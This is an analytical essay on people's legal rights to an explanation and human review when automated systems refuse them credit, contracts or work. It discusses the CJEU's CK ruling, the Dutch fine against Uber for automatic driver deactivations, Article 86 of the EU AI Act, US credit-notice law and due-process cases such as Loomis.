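The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company still has this duty when the procedure is complex, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy it, because most people could not follow either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

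Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance with such a rule. A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

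### Explanation, justification or evidence?

CK mainly won the right to an explanation. The judges reasoned that people cannot use their right to challenge a decision if they do not understand what led to it. They also required the explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", so the company cannot offer a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. If its real assessment differed from the one it described to her, it has to explain the difference.

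It is much less clear that CK won a justification. Dun & Bradstreet could explain accurately that it uses a customer's address and sex without defending either choice or saying why a 10-euro contract needs such a check. The duty to explain does not by itself require the company to argue that its rule is acceptable, though CK could object to those choices when she contests the decision, and discrimination law might help her.

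A person refused by an automated decision has some evidence she can test. Her right to see her data, which the Court treated as separate from the right to an explanation, lets her correct a wrong entry. The Court suggested explaining the decision by showing how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, a type of explanation that Freiesleben and colleagues proved too weak to show that a refusal was mistaken. They read the GDPR as already covering stronger evidence, such as what-if access, but the Court has not gone that far.

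The court did not adopt the expert's list either. A short, plain explanation suits someone reading the letter alone, while someone with a statistician's help would get more from the formula and the other customers' scores. Under the ruling, a judge or regulator may look at that material and perhaps pass some of it on. The testing can therefore happen, but CK depends on an official to do it or to let her do it, much as she would under a system of audits.

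### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far for breaching Article 22. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority handled complaints that 171 French drivers had made through a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme.

Between 2018 and 2022, according to a Dutch data protection authority summary published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the systems closed the account permanently. In either case, the driver could no longer earn money through Uber. The summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, adds that Uber did not tell drivers enough about the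 automated decisions and has since stopped the violations.

The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to the "complete absence" of human involvement in the process. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a person should have reviewed the decisions before they took effect, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A review after a driver protested would have come too late to prevent a loss of income, which begins when the account closes.

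Uber disputes the finding. Its spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and chances for drivers to dispute decisions (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and by early October no court had given a final decision, so the result is uncertain. Other large privacy fines have not survived in court, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Judges in Rome threw out OpenAI's penalty of 15 million euros in 2026, and judges in Luxembourg returned Amazon's case, over 746 million euros, to the authority that had fined it.

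The fine makes it expensive for other companies to leave people out of such decisions. The drivers benefit mostly indirectly, since the money does not go to them and a driver who lost income in 2019 would need to claim compensation separately. But the same complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers and 290 million for transferring data outside the EU. The drivers succeeded because they complained together through an association, and a regulator with powers of investigation did what none of them could have done alone.

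### A new right for people whom a human refused

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* fills part of the gap left by the word "solely". It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers most software for judging creditworthiness, sifting job applications and allocating public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that this right covers decisions with a human in the loop. The woman whom the loan officer refused would qualify for an explanation, but Article 86 gives her no right to contest the decision.

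It is less clear whether she can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU amended the Act and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the article has applied since August.

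A lender could still argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, which already exists. The lender could also cite the amended Article 111, under which the Act generally applies to high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that installed its software in 2026 and left the design unchanged might therefore claim that it never owes her an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Courts will have to decide how far to accept these arguments.

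Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would "significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decision-making", according to an alert from the law firm Steptoe (*The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*). One change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next. In early December the existing Article 22 was still the law.

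### Reasons without review in the United States

An American credit applicant has a firmer right to reasons than a European one, but a weaker right to a hearing. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell her that it has refused her, and it must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether software, an employee or both made the decision. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score, and the reasons it gives must be the actual reasons for the refusal.

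These notices can still give very little detail. Under the official commentary on the rules, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. An applicant given this reason cannot tell whether she has lived at her address too briefly, or how much longer she would have needed.

Under a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the lender used a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy, which would show the other woman's default, and dispute mistakes. The agency must investigate, usually within 30 days. But neither law requires the lender to reconsider her application once the agency has corrected the report. She has to apply again, and the offer may no longer be available.

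When the government makes the decision, people can also invoke their constitutional right to due process. Two well-known cases show that the success of such a claim depends heavily on what the court thinks the software decided.

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the tool had calculated the score, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he had been able to check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than a particular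 high-risk individual. The warnings accurately described the problems Loomis had raised, but they gave neither him nor later defendants a way to find out whether a score was wrong.

In May 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to take a due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their performance scores were right. Their school district rated them partly with a system called EVAAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and low scores could contribute to dismissal. The company behind the system kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis might change everyone else's. The judge dismissed the teachers' other constitutional claims, including one that the scoring was irrational.

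The district settled that autumn and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The Houston judge had also suggested that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that a public body that could not give its employees a fair process without revealing them might have to stop using the system. The European judges later gave a different answer on trade secrecy.

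The court thought it was enough that Loomis had been told what went into his score. The teachers persuaded their judge that they needed to be able to check their scores. Neither case helps much against a private lender, which has no constitutional duty to provide due process.

Some states have begun to legislate for private companies, and Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, goes further than most. If a company uses profiling for a decision with serious effects, the person affected has the right to question the result, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, learn what she could have done to get a different one. She can also review the data used and, if they were wrong, have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. These rights are almost exactly what a refused applicant needs, but the law exempts banks and does not cover people acting as employees or job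 applicants, so it leaves out many of the decisions that matter most. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

California's rules on discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Its separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which include rights to notice and access, do not bind businesses until January 2027.

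### Whether any of this changes decisions

The best evidence that a right to check can change results comes from credit reports. In a 2013 study, the US Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 people check their reports with expert help. One in four found an error that might affect their score. Of those who filed a dispute, four in five got some change to a report. About one in eight participants had their credit score change, and one in twenty moved into a better risk category, where loans are often cheaper.

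The participants were ordinary consumers, not people a lender had just refused, and they had expert help that most applicants lack. The study also measured whether their reports changed, not whether they got loans. It still supports giving people their files, because a quarter of those who looked at their reports found errors, and a notice that says "length of residence" would have revealed few of these errors.

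Comparable figures for Europe would show how many people ask for human intervention under Article 22(3) and how many decisions change as a result. The article does not require organisations to publish either number. So nobody can work out what share of refusals these challenges reverse, as was possible for Medicare Advantage. What the public record does show is how slowly the leading cases moved:

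| Who complained | Starting point | Latest known result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ, over a loan | Complaint in October 2018 | EU ruling in December 2023, with issues left for the German court | 5 years |
| CK, over a phone contract | Austrian ruling in October 2019 | EU ruling in February 2025, with issues left for the Austrian court | 5 years |
| French Uber drivers | Complaint in 2020 | Fine in August 2026, under appeal | 6 years |

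Test cases take longer than ordinary ones, and their answers help later applicants, but CK already had a final court order in her favour in 2019. The company could leave the order unfulfilled because the enforcing authority recorded the duty as met. Her case is the clearest support for the charge that compliance can be hollow, because the information the company had sent her appeared to contradict the decision it was supposed to explain.

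Human review can become a formality in the same way. In a separate case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal found in 2023 that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The Dutch authority has since drafted guidance under which human review counts only if reviewers have real authority to overrule the software and use it when the case calls for it, PPC Land reports. Such guidance is needed because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies an incentive to add a person to the process. If that person merely confirms the software's output, the company may appear to have escaped Article 22 even though the applicant has gained nothing.

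Written procedures don't show whether human review is meaningful, since a company can give its reviewers full authority on paper but only ten seconds per file. A regulator could test this by adding five refusals it knows to be wrong to a reviewer's ordinary workload. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong refusals would miss all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If the reviewer confirmed all five, the regulator would have good reason to treat the company's decisions as automated, despite its written procedures.
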